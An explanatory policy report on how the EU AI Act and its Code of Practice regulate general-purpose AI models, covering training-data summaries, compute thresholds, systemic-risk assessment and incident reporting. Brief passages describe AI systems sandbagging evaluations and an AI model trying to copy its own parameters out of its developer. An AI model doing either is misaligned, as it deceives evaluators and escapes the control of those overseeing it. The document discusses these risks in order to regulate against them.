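Outsiders can judge only the public summaries, because the other documentation is mostly confidential. Few summaries were available in the first months after August 2025. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched exhaustively and found five by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. In March, an article in Tech Policy Press (2026) reported that there were still none from OpenAI, Google or xAI.

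Most of the summaries appeared around the time the Commission could start to impose fines. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, counted 39 on 7 August 2026. The lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* tracker now lists 80 summaries, and 46 models that should have one but apparently do not. In August the lab had found only one summary from a Chinese company, MiniMax. The tracker now also includes ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent.

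The count of missing summaries is less certain than the count of published ones, because the lab calls its analysis preliminary and related models may share a summary if its content is the same for all of them. For example, OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. If one summary covers both models, the template requires it to name both.

The quality of the summaries is a bigger problem than their number. The lab grades each summary for transparency and usefulness using 242 checks. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta get C or C+ for transparency and C or D+ for usefulness. Smaller European projects such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative get the best grades. The grades are the researchers' own judgement, and a C does not mean that a provider broke the law. The grades also cannot show whether a summary is true, since outsiders cannot compare it with the training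 data.

Some of the faults the lab reported in August are plain departures from the template, however:

- No provider listed the websites it had crawled.
- Some, including Mistral, did not name their crawlers.
- xAI's summary for Grok did not mention removing child sexual abuse material, in the section on illegal content.

Some summaries were also vague. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a certain method to filter illegal content, so readers can't tell whether it did. Most providers that used Common Crawl did not state which version, so nobody can look up which pages it contained. The lab also had trouble finding the summaries. OpenAI's, for example, was on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation.

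There is less evidence on older models, and much of it comes from Microsoft. The company has published summaries for several models from before August 2025, well ahead of the deadline, but the lab is still evaluating most of them. The lab gave the summary for Phi-4, released in December 2024, a D for transparency and an F for usefulness. The summary for Pleias 1.0, released the same month, got an A and an A+. Pleias trained its models on openly licensed and public-domain text, which is much easier to document than scraped web pages. Still, the comparison suggests that a model's age matters less than the records its developer kept.

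### Criticism of the transparency rules

Open Future, a European think tank on digital policy, disagrees with the Commission about how much a summary should reveal. It had proposed its own template with precise figures for the size and composition of datasets. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, it welcomed the scope of the Commission's template, which covers pre-training through fine-tuning, but objected to the broad ranges. In *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, it added that major providers were releasing new models without meeting even this lower standard.

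Blankvoort and colleagues developed their own method for judging summaries because, they say, the Commission explains how to fill in the template but gives readers no way to tell whether a summary is good enough. They also cite an earlier analysis of Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, which found that only 44.2% of the models there had a model card (a standard description of a model). Many of those models were probably hobby projects, so the figure is weak evidence about large companies, but it does suggest that the Act could not build on an established habit of good documentation.

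A more basic objection applies to data-transparency laws in general. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares them to nutrition labels and argues that their designers have paid too little attention to research on which disclosures work. A label helps if the reader can act on it. By that standard, the domain list is the most useful part of the Commission's template, because a publisher who finds its website there can ask for a licence or go to court, but no provider had completed the list by August. The image count is less useful, because a photographer cannot act on the information that a model's training data contained between 1 million and 1 billion images.

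## Which general-purpose models are presumed to carry systemic risk?

Training compute is the main test for whether a model is general-purpose and whether it carries systemic risk, partly because a developer can estimate it before training the model.

### When is a model general-purpose?

The Act defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality" and its ability to perform many distinct tasks competently, but gives no figures. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model is normally general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or create images or video from a text prompt.

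Training compute grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of training data, so one threshold can cover both. Recital 98 treats models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as general-purpose, and the threshold of 10^23 FLOP is roughly the compute needed to train one. But among the Commission's examples, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters falls below the threshold because it took only 7.5×10^22 FLOP to train, while one with 600 million parameters took 1.3×10^23 FLOP and exceeds it.

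A model that writes songs from text prompts can pass the test because lyrics are language, but it isn't general-purpose if it can do little else. In exceptional cases, a model that fails the test is still general-purpose because it can perform a wide range of distinct tasks well.

### Two routes into the systemic-risk category

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). The Commission can also use the criteria in Annex XIII to designate a model as carrying systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

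Under the first route, a model is classified by its capabilities, and the compute figure only creates a presumption that it has them. A model that took 5×10^24 FLOP to train but performs as well as the best models therefore belongs in the category, even if the Commission never designates it. It is less clear whether its provider must notify the Commission. Article 52 requires notification when a model has high-impact capabilities, but the Commission currently recognises only two triggers: reaching the 10^25 FLOP threshold, and modifying a model already in the category enough to become a provider. On that reading, a developer could match the best models with less compute and not have to notify the Commission, which would then have to find the model itself.

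### Estimating the compute of Llama 3.1 405B

For many language models, a provider can estimate training compute from two numbers:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data, counting repeats. The 6 is a rule of thumb for the number of operations per parameter that training requires for each token, about two to make a prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

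Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 and let people download its parameters. According to Meta's published figures, it has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405×10^9) × (15.6×10^12) ≈ 3.8×10^25 FLOP

That is almost four times the threshold. The model passed 10^25 FLOP after about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the way through its training. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same data would have taken about 6.6×10^24 FLOP and stayed below the threshold.

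The formula assumes that every parameter is used for every token. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token, so putting their total number of parameters into the formula would give too high a result.

The other hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips, the training time in seconds, the chips' peak speed and the average share of that speed they achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, a small language model took 370,000 chip-hours to train on chips with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second each. If the chips averaged 50% of that speed, training used about 6.6×10^23 FLOP.

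The European Commission accepts an error of up to 30% in estimates of training compute if the provider documents its method and assumptions. This makes no difference for Llama 3.1 405B, but a model with an estimate of 9×10^24 FLOP could have used 1.17×10^25, which is above the threshold. The guidelines contain no rule for that case. A provider that close to the threshold would be wise to contact the AI Office.

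### What counts besides pre-training

For the 10^23 test, only compute that directly updates the model's parameters counts. For the 10^25 test, the provider must add up everything that contributed to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions:

| Counts towards 10^25 FLOP | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Evaluations and adversarial testing |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not public | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
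| Training other models whose parameters the provider merged into this one or used as its starting point | Training a larger model from which the provider distilled this one |
| | Training separate models that score this model's answers during training |
| | Failed experiments and research that only taught the staff something |

Synthetic data includes the rejects. If a developer generates 100 examples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts.

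The exception for distillation could leave some capable models outside the presumption. A developer can spend 10^26 FLOP on a large model and use its output to train a small one that inherits much of its ability. The developer counts the compute used to train the small model and to generate any private data for it, but not the 10^26 FLOP. If the total stays below 10^25 FLOP, the presumption doesn't apply. The developer could not easily also argue that the small model is the same model as the large one and so keeps its 2027 deadline, because the small model would then share the large one's classification.

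Outsiders can rarely check these figures. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers called on the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers declare, including their compute.

### Notification within two weeks

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the 10^25 FLOP threshold or learning that its model will meet it. Developers allocate compute before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the run starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two weeks begin then, possibly many months before release. If it is below, the provider must keep monitoring the total, since later training also counts.

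In the notification, providers must state the estimated compute to two significant figures and describe how they estimated it. They file it through EU SEND, the Commission's secure document platform, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

Developers that had trained or were training such a model on 2 August 2025, and planned to release it after that date, had two weeks from then to notify the Commission. Llama 3.1 405B was already on the market, so Meta presumably has until 2 August 2027 to do so.

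### What can a provider argue?

Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, a provider may argue in its notification to the European Commission that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its "specific characteristics".

A provider can argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities even though its training compute exceeds the threshold. It should submit benchmark results, or forecasts if training is not finished, and the Commission strongly advises including details such as the architecture, training data and expected use of tools. The burden of proof is on the provider, whose arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission also considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold, so a provider has a better chance of succeeding with a model at 1.1×10^25 FLOP than with one at 10^26.

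Alternatively, the provider can accept that the model has high-impact capabilities and argue that it still poses no systemic risk. It is hard to think of a convincing argument for this, because the Commission does not accept the most obvious one, which is that existing or planned safeguards make the model safe. In its view, a model with safeguards still poses risks that the provider must keep assessing and mitigating. If safeguards counted, a provider could escape the category by promising a filter against questions about weapons, and Article 55 would then not require it to check whether the filter works.

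The line between a safeguard and a characteristic is not always clear. Removing all virology papers from the training data is a safeguard, but it may also leave the model with little information about viruses, which is a characteristic of the model. The developer could mention this under the first option, but it would probably not help much, because the same model could still be among the best at breaking into computer networks.

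The provider's duties continue after it sends its arguments. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end on the day it informs the provider. If it intends to reject them, the provider can first see a draft of the decision and respond. After an acceptance, the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can then reverse its decision.

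### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can designate a model as carrying systemic risk on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises it. According to European Commission guidance, the criteria in Annex XIII include the model's evaluated capabilities, number of users, scalability and access to tools. The Commission adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive, which matters for models behind AI agents.

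A provider's duties then begin when the Commission informs it of the decision. But if the Commission designates a model because its provider failed to notify the Commission, the duties apply from the day the model met the condition, and the provider may face a fine. After six months, a provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation under Annex XIII if it has new, detailed and objective reasons. If the Commission refuses, the provider can ask again six months later.

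### Can an old model leave the category?

High-impact capabilities are defined relative to the most advanced models, and the European Commission expects the required level to rise over time. The 10^25 threshold stays the same until the Commission changes it, so an old model can fall far behind the best models and still be presumed to have high-impact capabilities.

Meta has a good argument that Llama 3.1 405B should not be classified as carrying systemic risk. The Commission judges whether a model is among the most advanced "at the time of notification". If Meta notifies the Commission in early 2027, it can compare this 2024 model with the best models of 2027, and should easily show that it is not among the most advanced. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer, so Meta would do well to send its arguments several months before August 2027, because the duties could otherwise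 begin before the Commission has decided.

A company that released a similar model in September 2025 and notified it on time is worse off. Article 52 allows it to present arguments "with its notification", which it submitted two years earlier, when its model was closer to the frontier. The right to a reassessment covers only models that the Commission has designated under Annex XIII. Read literally, the procedure gives this company no later opportunity to contest the presumption, however outdated its model becomes.

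The company could reply that a model without high-impact capabilities no longer meets the condition in Article 51. This is a good argument, and nothing in Article 52 prevents the Commission from considering it. But the company would be taking a risk if it stopped its assessments before the Commission or a court agreed.

It is debatable whether old models should ever leave the systemic-risk category. A model that could help someone attack a hospital's computers in 2025 can still do so in 2027. But the attacker would probably choose a newer and better model, and the Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities. Continued duties for the old model also cost the provider money that it could spend on assessing its current models.

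The Commission could remove the presumption for many old models at once by raising the compute threshold. Article 51(3) requires it to adjust the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It had not changed the threshold by 27 July 2026, the date of the text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*. Raising the threshold would also remove the presumption for newer models that achieve more with less compute, so the Commission would need another way to identify them, such as a benchmark.

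### Which models are in the category now?

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission does not seem to have published one by early December 2026. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), citing the news site heise, reports that in September the Commission would not comment on which model versions are available in the EU.

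The AI Office must have at least a working list of models with systemic risk. According to Mätzler, it asked their providers extra questions when it sent out its first formal information requests in August 2026. The Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* confirms that the office has received information from providers since 2025, but names no models. The Commission's public pages on the procedure do not mention any decision to accept or reject a provider's arguments, so companies cannot learn from earlier cases.

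Because the list is missing, a company that wants to modify someone else's model without knowing its training compute may have to guess whether that model carries systemic risk. In that case, the compute limit for the modification depends on the answer.

### ESM3, a biology model outside the category

A model can be dangerous without being general-purpose. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines ESM3, a 2024 model that designs proteins. A user enters what they know about a protein's sequence, structure or function, and ESM3 predicts the rest. Its developer, EvolutionaryScale, offers versions with 7 and 98 billion parameters through an API with safety filters, but anyone can download the version with 1.4 billion parameters.

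The paper divides a biological attack into seven steps, from the intention to the release of a pathogen, and judges that ESM3 could make four of them easier. Small improvements at several steps can add up. If an attacker had an independent 50% chance at each of the seven steps, the attack would succeed about 0.8% of the time. With a 60% chance at four of them, it would succeed about 1.6% of the time. These percentages are invented, and the paper has no measured ones. It bases its ratings on ESM3's documentation and describes them as subjective. It also cites Peppin and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that current biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk.

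The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk only if it is general-purpose. ESM3 fails the test in the guidelines because it produces proteins, not human language, images or video. It also resembles the Commission's examples of models that are too narrow to qualify, such as one for "modelling weather patterns or physical systems".

Qureshi and colleagues think the Act itself allows a broader interpretation. It does not define "significant generality", ESM3 has more than a billion parameters, and Annex XIII mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output. They recommend that the Commission read "generality" more broadly, designate ESM3 and then revise its guidelines. The legislators could also amend the Act so that the Commission can designate dangerous models that are not general-purpose.

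The paper reports that training the smallest version took 1.07×10^24 FLOP on 771 billion tokens, but this compute figure is probably wrong. By the formula above, one pass through that data takes only about 6.5×10^21 FLOP, so the developer would have needed about 165 passes. The figure fits the largest version much better. The version that anyone can download therefore probably fails the compute half of the test as well, which would make the gap wider than the paper describes.

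They also overlook that, under the guidelines, a model that fails the test can exceptionally still be general-purpose if it performs a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission could therefore consider whether ESM3 qualifies without first revising the guidelines. It would still have to explain why predicting a protein's structure and designing a new protein are more varied tasks than composing music and writing the lyrics.

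The case for designating ESM3 is also weakest on this point. The legislators wrote these rules for models that can do many different things, and ESM3's tasks all concern proteins. The reference to biological sequences in Annex XIII doesn't change this, because a general-purpose model can also process them. If every model with several uses in one field were general-purpose, the category would include a lot of harmless scientific software, whose providers would have to provide documentation and training summaries.

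Article 55 does not currently apply to ESM3, but amending the Act would be a sounder remedy than stretching the meaning of "general". An amendment would take longer, and might achieve little for this model. Even if the Commission designated ESM3 tomorrow, its provider would presumably have until August 2027 to comply, and could not take back copies already downloaded.

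## How is a systemic-risk assessment carried out and reported?

Article 55 requires the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. The evaluation must follow standardised protocols, according to the text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces. The assessment must cover risks from developing the model as well as from releasing and using it, so the provider must start it before the model is finished.

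The article doesn't explain how to do any of this. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives the details in its Safety and Security chapter. Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote the chapter, which sets out ten commitments for companies that sign the code.

### The company-wide framework

A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework for the whole company. It describes how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk, how much risk it accepts, and who is responsible for what. The company must approve the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of its model, and at least two weeks before release.

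In the framework, the company also estimates, for each main risk, when it will have a model more dangerous than any it has now. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but it must explain its assumptions.

Responsibility for risk has four parts: overseeing the process, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking independently that it is adequate. A company can be confident of meeting this commitment if, among other things, the executive who monitors risk doesn't also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) includes a detailed checklist for assigning these roles.

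At least every 12 months after release, the company checks whether the framework is still adequate and whether the company has followed it. It must record any departures from the framework and the reasons for them. The company sends the AI Office the unredacted framework, and every update, within five business days of approval.

Companies can build on their existing frameworks. OpenAI has had a "Preparedness Framework" for serious risks since 2023. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) describes its newer Frontier Governance Framework as an addition that explains how the company's practices fit the Code and other laws. For developers without a framework, the evaluation organisation METR (2025) has put a template into the public domain.

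### Which risks must the provider assess?

Every signatory must assess four risks for each model:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks: the model could make it much easier to develop or use such weapons, or make an attack or accident much worse.
- Loss of control: people could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence: the model could enable large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example by finding security flaws and writing the code to exploit them.
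- Harmful manipulation: someone could use the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

The provider also has to look for other systemic risks, starting with a list of possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Samwald and colleagues give examples to draw on, including major accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy and concentration of power. The provider adds what it knows from incidents, similar models and the AI Office.

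The developer then checks each risk against the Act's definition of systemic risk. Suppose it notices that some users become emotionally dependent on its chatbot. Public mental health is on the list of examples, and with 100 million users the harm would be widespread. The developer still has to ask whether the risk is specific to the most advanced models. If older chatbots cause the same dependence, it could argue that the risk isn't systemic, but that argument fails if dependence grows as models get better at reading people.

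The provider writes scenarios for each risk it has identified. In one for cyber offence, a small criminal group might use the model to break into a hospital's network and demand a ransom. The scenarios determine how hard the provider has to test.

### Analysing each risk

The provider gathers background information, evaluates the model, maps the steps by which harm could occur, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. It also monitors the model after release. The background information can come from literature reviews, incident databases and expert interviews, and it should shape the evaluations.

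The main difficulty in an evaluation is finding out what the model can do at its best. Under the Code, testers must be at least as skilled as the people who would misuse the model in the scenario. If the criminals in the hospital example would connect the model to hacking tools and let it work for days, testers must do more than ask it questions about hacking. They must also reduce the chance that the model detects the test and deliberately performs badly (sandbagging).

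Test teams need suitable access, including to a version with few or no safeguards where one exists. They also need enough time, and under the chapter at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Some testing must be open-ended, because fixed tasks only reveal abilities that someone thought to look for.

The final estimate can be a phrase, such as "Probability: unlikely, impact: high", or numbers, such as a percentage probability combined with an amount of damage in euros.

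### Risk tiers and the decision to go ahead

The provider decides whether a risk is acceptable by comparing the results with *risk tiers*, which are levels of danger defined mainly by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current level, so a provider whose model reaches the top tier has to define a higher one. For each tier, the framework describes the safeguards a model at that level would need.

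OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has tiers for all four specified risks. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, a model at Tier 3 for cyber offence could find and build working zero-day exploits, which attack flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about and so hasn't fixed.

Suppose a model finds such flaws in tests and writes working exploits for some of them, but only with hints from an expert. On a strict reading, the model hasn't reached Tier 3. But the Code requires a safety margin to allow for weak testing and for improvements after the assessment. Better tools might soon replace the expert, so a careful developer would apply the Tier 3 safeguards anyway, perhaps by restricting the most dangerous functions to vetted security researchers.

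A provider may release a model that has reached a risk tier if it can justify why the risk is acceptable with the safeguards in place. If it can't, it must hold the model back, restrict it or add safeguards, and then repeat the assessment. It may have to withdraw a model that is already on the market.

### Safety and security measures

Safety measures limit what people can do with the model. They include filtering training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring inputs and outputs, and giving access in stages. The measures must hold up against people who try to get round them, and the provider must consider how it releases the model. A filter that works well on the provider's servers offers little protection once anyone can download the model, because users can run it without the filter.

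Security measures stop people from stealing the model. The provider defines which attackers it wants to withstand. These must include outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals who have several months, up to €1 million and existing attack infrastructure. They must also include insiders, a term that covers an AI model trying to copy its own parameters out of the company. The measures include encryption, background checks and a register of every device that holds the parameters.

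A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. By August 2027, the best downloadable models will very probably outperform most models from 2024, so developers of those older models will have few obligations under this part of the Code. The exemption makes sense, since stealing an exempt model would give a thief no more capability than they could get by downloading another. But Article 55 contains no such exemption and still requires an "adequate" level of protection.

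### The Model Report

The provider records the assessment in a *Safety and Security Model Report* for the AI Office. Its main contents are:

- a description of the model, its versions, how people use it and how the provider intends it to behave
- the reasons why the provider considers the risks acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold
- the evaluation results and methods, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
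- the safety and security measures, including the limits of the safety measures
- reports from outside evaluators, or an explanation of why there were none
- plans for developing the model over the next six months

The conditions are especially useful for a model that stays on the market for years. Suppose a developer argues that its model can't carry out a long cyberattack because it loses track after an hour. If someone then releases free software that keeps the model on task for a day, the argument no longer holds, and the developer must reassess the model even if the developer hasn't changed it.

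### When does the provider have to assess the model again?

The Code combines continuous checks with full assessments at certain points:

| When | What the signatory does |
|---|---|
| At set points during development and after release, for example after a certain amount of training | Runs lighter tests, such as automated ones |
| Before release | Completes a full assessment |
| By the day of release | Gives the AI Office the Model Report |
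| Before releasing a change that undermines the reasons for accepting the risk | Completes a full assessment and updates the report |
| Within a reasonable time of learning of other such grounds, such as a serious incident | Does the same |
| At least every six months, for its most capable models | Does the same |

The provider sends the AI Office an updated report within five business days after the report is approved. If the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider may deliver a report up to 15 business days late, but in the meantime it must send an interim version that gives its reasons for going ahead.

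The six-month update requires a new assessment, but the provider can reuse any parts that are still appropriate. It can skip the update if the model's abilities, behaviour and access to tools haven't changed since the last report, or if it will release a more capable model within a month.

A developer does not need to carry out a full assessment before every new version of a model. The reasons for accepting the risk probably still hold if the developer retrains the model to write in a friendlier tone, but they may not if it gives the model control of a web browser.

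The chapter has no separate timetable for models released before August 2025. A full assessment before release is no longer possible for them, so the sensible reading is that the assessment and the first Model Report are due by 2 August 2027. After that, a model from 2024 will rarely be among its developer's most capable, so the six-month rule will rarely apply. The developer will then have to update the report only when something undermines the report's reasoning. It can cover several models in one report if the assessment of one makes no sense without the others.

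### Reporting serious incidents

The European Commission interprets "serious incident" as any incident or malfunction of the model that directly or indirectly leads to one of the harms in the Act's definition for AI systems, such as a death. It also includes serious cybersecurity breaches, for example the theft of the model's parameters. The Code sets a deadline for the first report:

| What the model led to | Days to report |
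|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 |
| A death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 |

The reporting period starts on the day the provider learns that its model was involved, which may be long after the incident. The provider must report even if it only has a reasonable suspicion of involvement. Until the incident is resolved, the provider updates its report at least every four weeks. It sends a final report analysing the causes within 60 days of resolving the incident.

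This duty covers some harms that the risk assessment may leave out. If a language model causes a hiring tool to discriminate unlawfully, the bias probably isn't a systemic risk, but the developer may still have to report the discrimination within 15 days as a breach of fundamental rights law.

For a model released before August 2025, the duty to report incidents under Article 55 begins in August 2027 at the latest. A developer that waits until then to set up its records will have trouble because, as Samwald and colleagues point out, the relevant information is often scattered and may be lost by the time a company learns of an incident. Under the Code, developers start tracking this information before an incident occurs.

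### Keeping records

Signatories keep incident documentation for at least five years. They keep detailed descriptions of the model, its evaluations and its safeguards for at least ten years after release, and provide them to the AI Office on request. They must also be able to show how they made their key decisions.

The public sees less, because a signatory publishes summaries of its framework and Model Reports only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. It may remove sensitive commercial information from them.

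### When does the provider need outside evaluators?

As well as running its own tests, a signatory needs evaluations by qualified outside experts who don't depend on it financially or in any other way. It can skip the outside evaluations if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, or if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

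After release, the provider must also give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The provider may not retaliate against evaluators for publishing their findings if they follow certain rules, and it normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

It is not yet clear who counts as qualified and independent. Few customers need this kind of work, so an evaluator may earn most of its income from one developer, and it could then hardly be called independent. In July 2026, the AI Office discussed a scoring system with experts from 19 organisations. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports support for the proposal, along with questions about how to score financial and management independence. The Commission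 has promised to take the immaturity of the field into account when it enforces the rules.

### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

A developer may release several models that are no more dangerous than one it already offers. The Code lightens the process for them. The provider picks a *safe reference model* and compares the new one with it, separately for each risk. The new model qualifies if:

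- the provider doesn't foresee any materially different way in which it could cause harm
- it scores no higher on relevant short benchmarks, apart from differences too small to matter
- nothing else suggests that the risk is materially greater

Suppose a new model scores 41% on a cyberattack benchmark, compared with 44% for the reference model, and 60% on a biology benchmark, compared with 52%. The new model may qualify for cyber offence, but not for biological risks. The developer then needs outside evaluators for biology but not for cyber offence. Only a model that qualifies for every risk is exempt from the six-month updates.

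The provider of a model that qualifies must still produce a Model Report and explain in it why the comparison is valid. The exceptions mainly concern outside evaluators, regular updates and public summaries.

Normally, a reference model must have passed a full assessment, and the AI Office must have its Model Report. For models released before the chapter was published on 10 July 2025, the provider need only know the model well and have no reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable. A provider can therefore justify lighter treatment for a model released in 2026 by comparing it with a 2024 model that nobody has assessed under the Code.

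The date is slightly earlier than the Act's cut-off. A model released on 20 July 2025 has until August 2027 to comply, but it can't serve as a reference until it has passed a full assessment.

This rule is reasonable because no model had been through the Code's process when the Code came out, so there would otherwise have been no reference models. Also, a model adds little risk if another with the same abilities has already been available for two years.

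However, a lack of known problems is weak evidence of safety if nobody has looked hard for them. Test methods have improved since 2024, and an old model may be able to do more with today's tools than its developer realised. The Code partly addresses this by requiring a wide safety margin when information about the reference model is missing. If a later assessment shows the reference model is not safe, the developer has six months to find another reference or apply the full process to the newer model. Until then, the newer model can stay on the market without outside testing.

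Developers could also use the comparison for older models. If a developer released three models in 2024, it could assess the strongest one fully and use it as the reference for the other two. The strongest model presumably can't be its own reference, because the chapter refers to the reference and "the other model" as separate models.

### What if a provider doesn't follow the Code?

A provider can meet Article 55 in its own way. According to paragraphs 94 to 96 of the European Commission's guidelines, it has to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they ensure compliance. One way to do this is a *gap analysis*, which compares the provider's measures with those in the Code. For a developer that lets people download its model, part of one might look like this invented example:

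| The Code | The provider's approach | Its explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators test the model before release | It gives 30 university researchers access two months before release | They have no financial ties to the company and may publish their results |
| Full assessment at least every six months for the most capable models | It repeats the assessment only when it releases new parameters | The parameters of a released version do not change |
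| Safety measures withstand attempts to remove them | It removes dangerous biology papers from the training data | Users can't switch this off as they could a filter |

The explanation in the first row could be convincing if the researchers have the right expertise and enough time. The second is weak because new tools can make a model more dangerous even if its parameters stay the same. The third covers only one risk, and the provider would have to test whether users can restore the missing knowledge by training the model further.

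Providers outside the Code can expect more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office knows less about how they work. The Commission will concentrate on whether signatories keep their commitments, and it may reduce a signatory's fine because of measures taken under the Code. A company that signs only some chapters gets these advantages only for those chapters.

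In practice, the Code influences all providers, whether or not they have signed it. According to Mätzler, the AI Office assumes in its first information requests that providers have either signed the Code or comply with "its three chapters another way". That assumption goes too far legally, because a provider that hasn't signed only has to comply with the Act and is free to argue that a measure in the Code isn't necessary for that.

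### Who has signed?

The European Commission announced the first 26 signatories on 1 August 2025 (Kroet, 2025). In September 2026, the Commission's list showed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules.

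Meta is the best-known company to have refused to sign the EU code of practice. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported its decision and said the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list of signatories either.

The list was longer in April 2026, when the European Commission named 28 full signatories. Eight are no longer listed and one has been added. None of the eight is a major developer, and the Commission doesn't explain the change on its page. The Safety and Security chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models, so we can learn little about it from the number of signatories. The AI Office chairs a taskforce of signatories, which is meant to ensure that they apply the Code consistently.

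### Does the Code neglect fundamental rights?

Signatories must look for risks in five areas, including fundamental rights, but none of the four compulsory risks is mainly about fundamental rights, though harmful manipulation comes closest. The provider is the first to decide whether a model's effects on privacy or discrimination count as systemic, and a company that would rather not find such a risk has wide discretion to conclude that there isn't one.

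The tiers in OpenAI's framework cover the four compulsory risks and no others. According to Blockport, the framework also defines systemic risk as a foreseeable event that could cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. If that summary is accurate, the definition is much narrower than the Act's, which expressly includes harm to fundamental rights and to society. A manipulated election might not meet OpenAI's definition, even though the framework has tiers for manipulation.

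The drafters have a good reply on ordinary bias, because weaker models also show it and it hardly fits the Act's definition of systemic risk. Data protection law, equality law and Article 9 address it more directly, although Article 9 doesn't cover exempt hiring tools.

The reply is less convincing for mass surveillance. An advanced model could let a government or company read and cross-check the private messages of millions of people, which once took thousands of officials. This risk grows with a model's capabilities and spreads easily, so it fits the Act's definition of systemic risk at least as well as manipulation does. It would have been reasonable to require providers to assess it too.

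The AI Office can correct some of this without changing the Code. Each Model Report must describe how the provider looked for risks beyond the four compulsory ones. If a provider dismisses privacy risks in two sentences, the office can ask for its reasoning.

### Can anyone compare the results?

The Code requires risk tiers to be measurable, but providers choose the tests and the scores. For example, to assess whether a model "significantly" lowers the barriers to making a biological weapon, one developer might give laboratory tasks to two groups of beginners, only one of which can use the model. Another might ask biologists to grade the model's written answers. Both could report a "moderate" risk, and nobody could tell which model was more dangerous.

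*Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published by the research organisation GovAI in October 2026, finds that providers use different methods, points of comparison and formats in their existing biological evaluations. Providers also concentrate on the standard version of a model and less consistently cover programmes that give selected users special access. GovAI recommends a standard format for reporting how much a model helps with biological tasks, and a fixed response for each capability threshold.

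In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues more broadly that every assessment depends on judgements about what "safe" means, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, but that providers don't have to disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make the decisions visible without dictating them.

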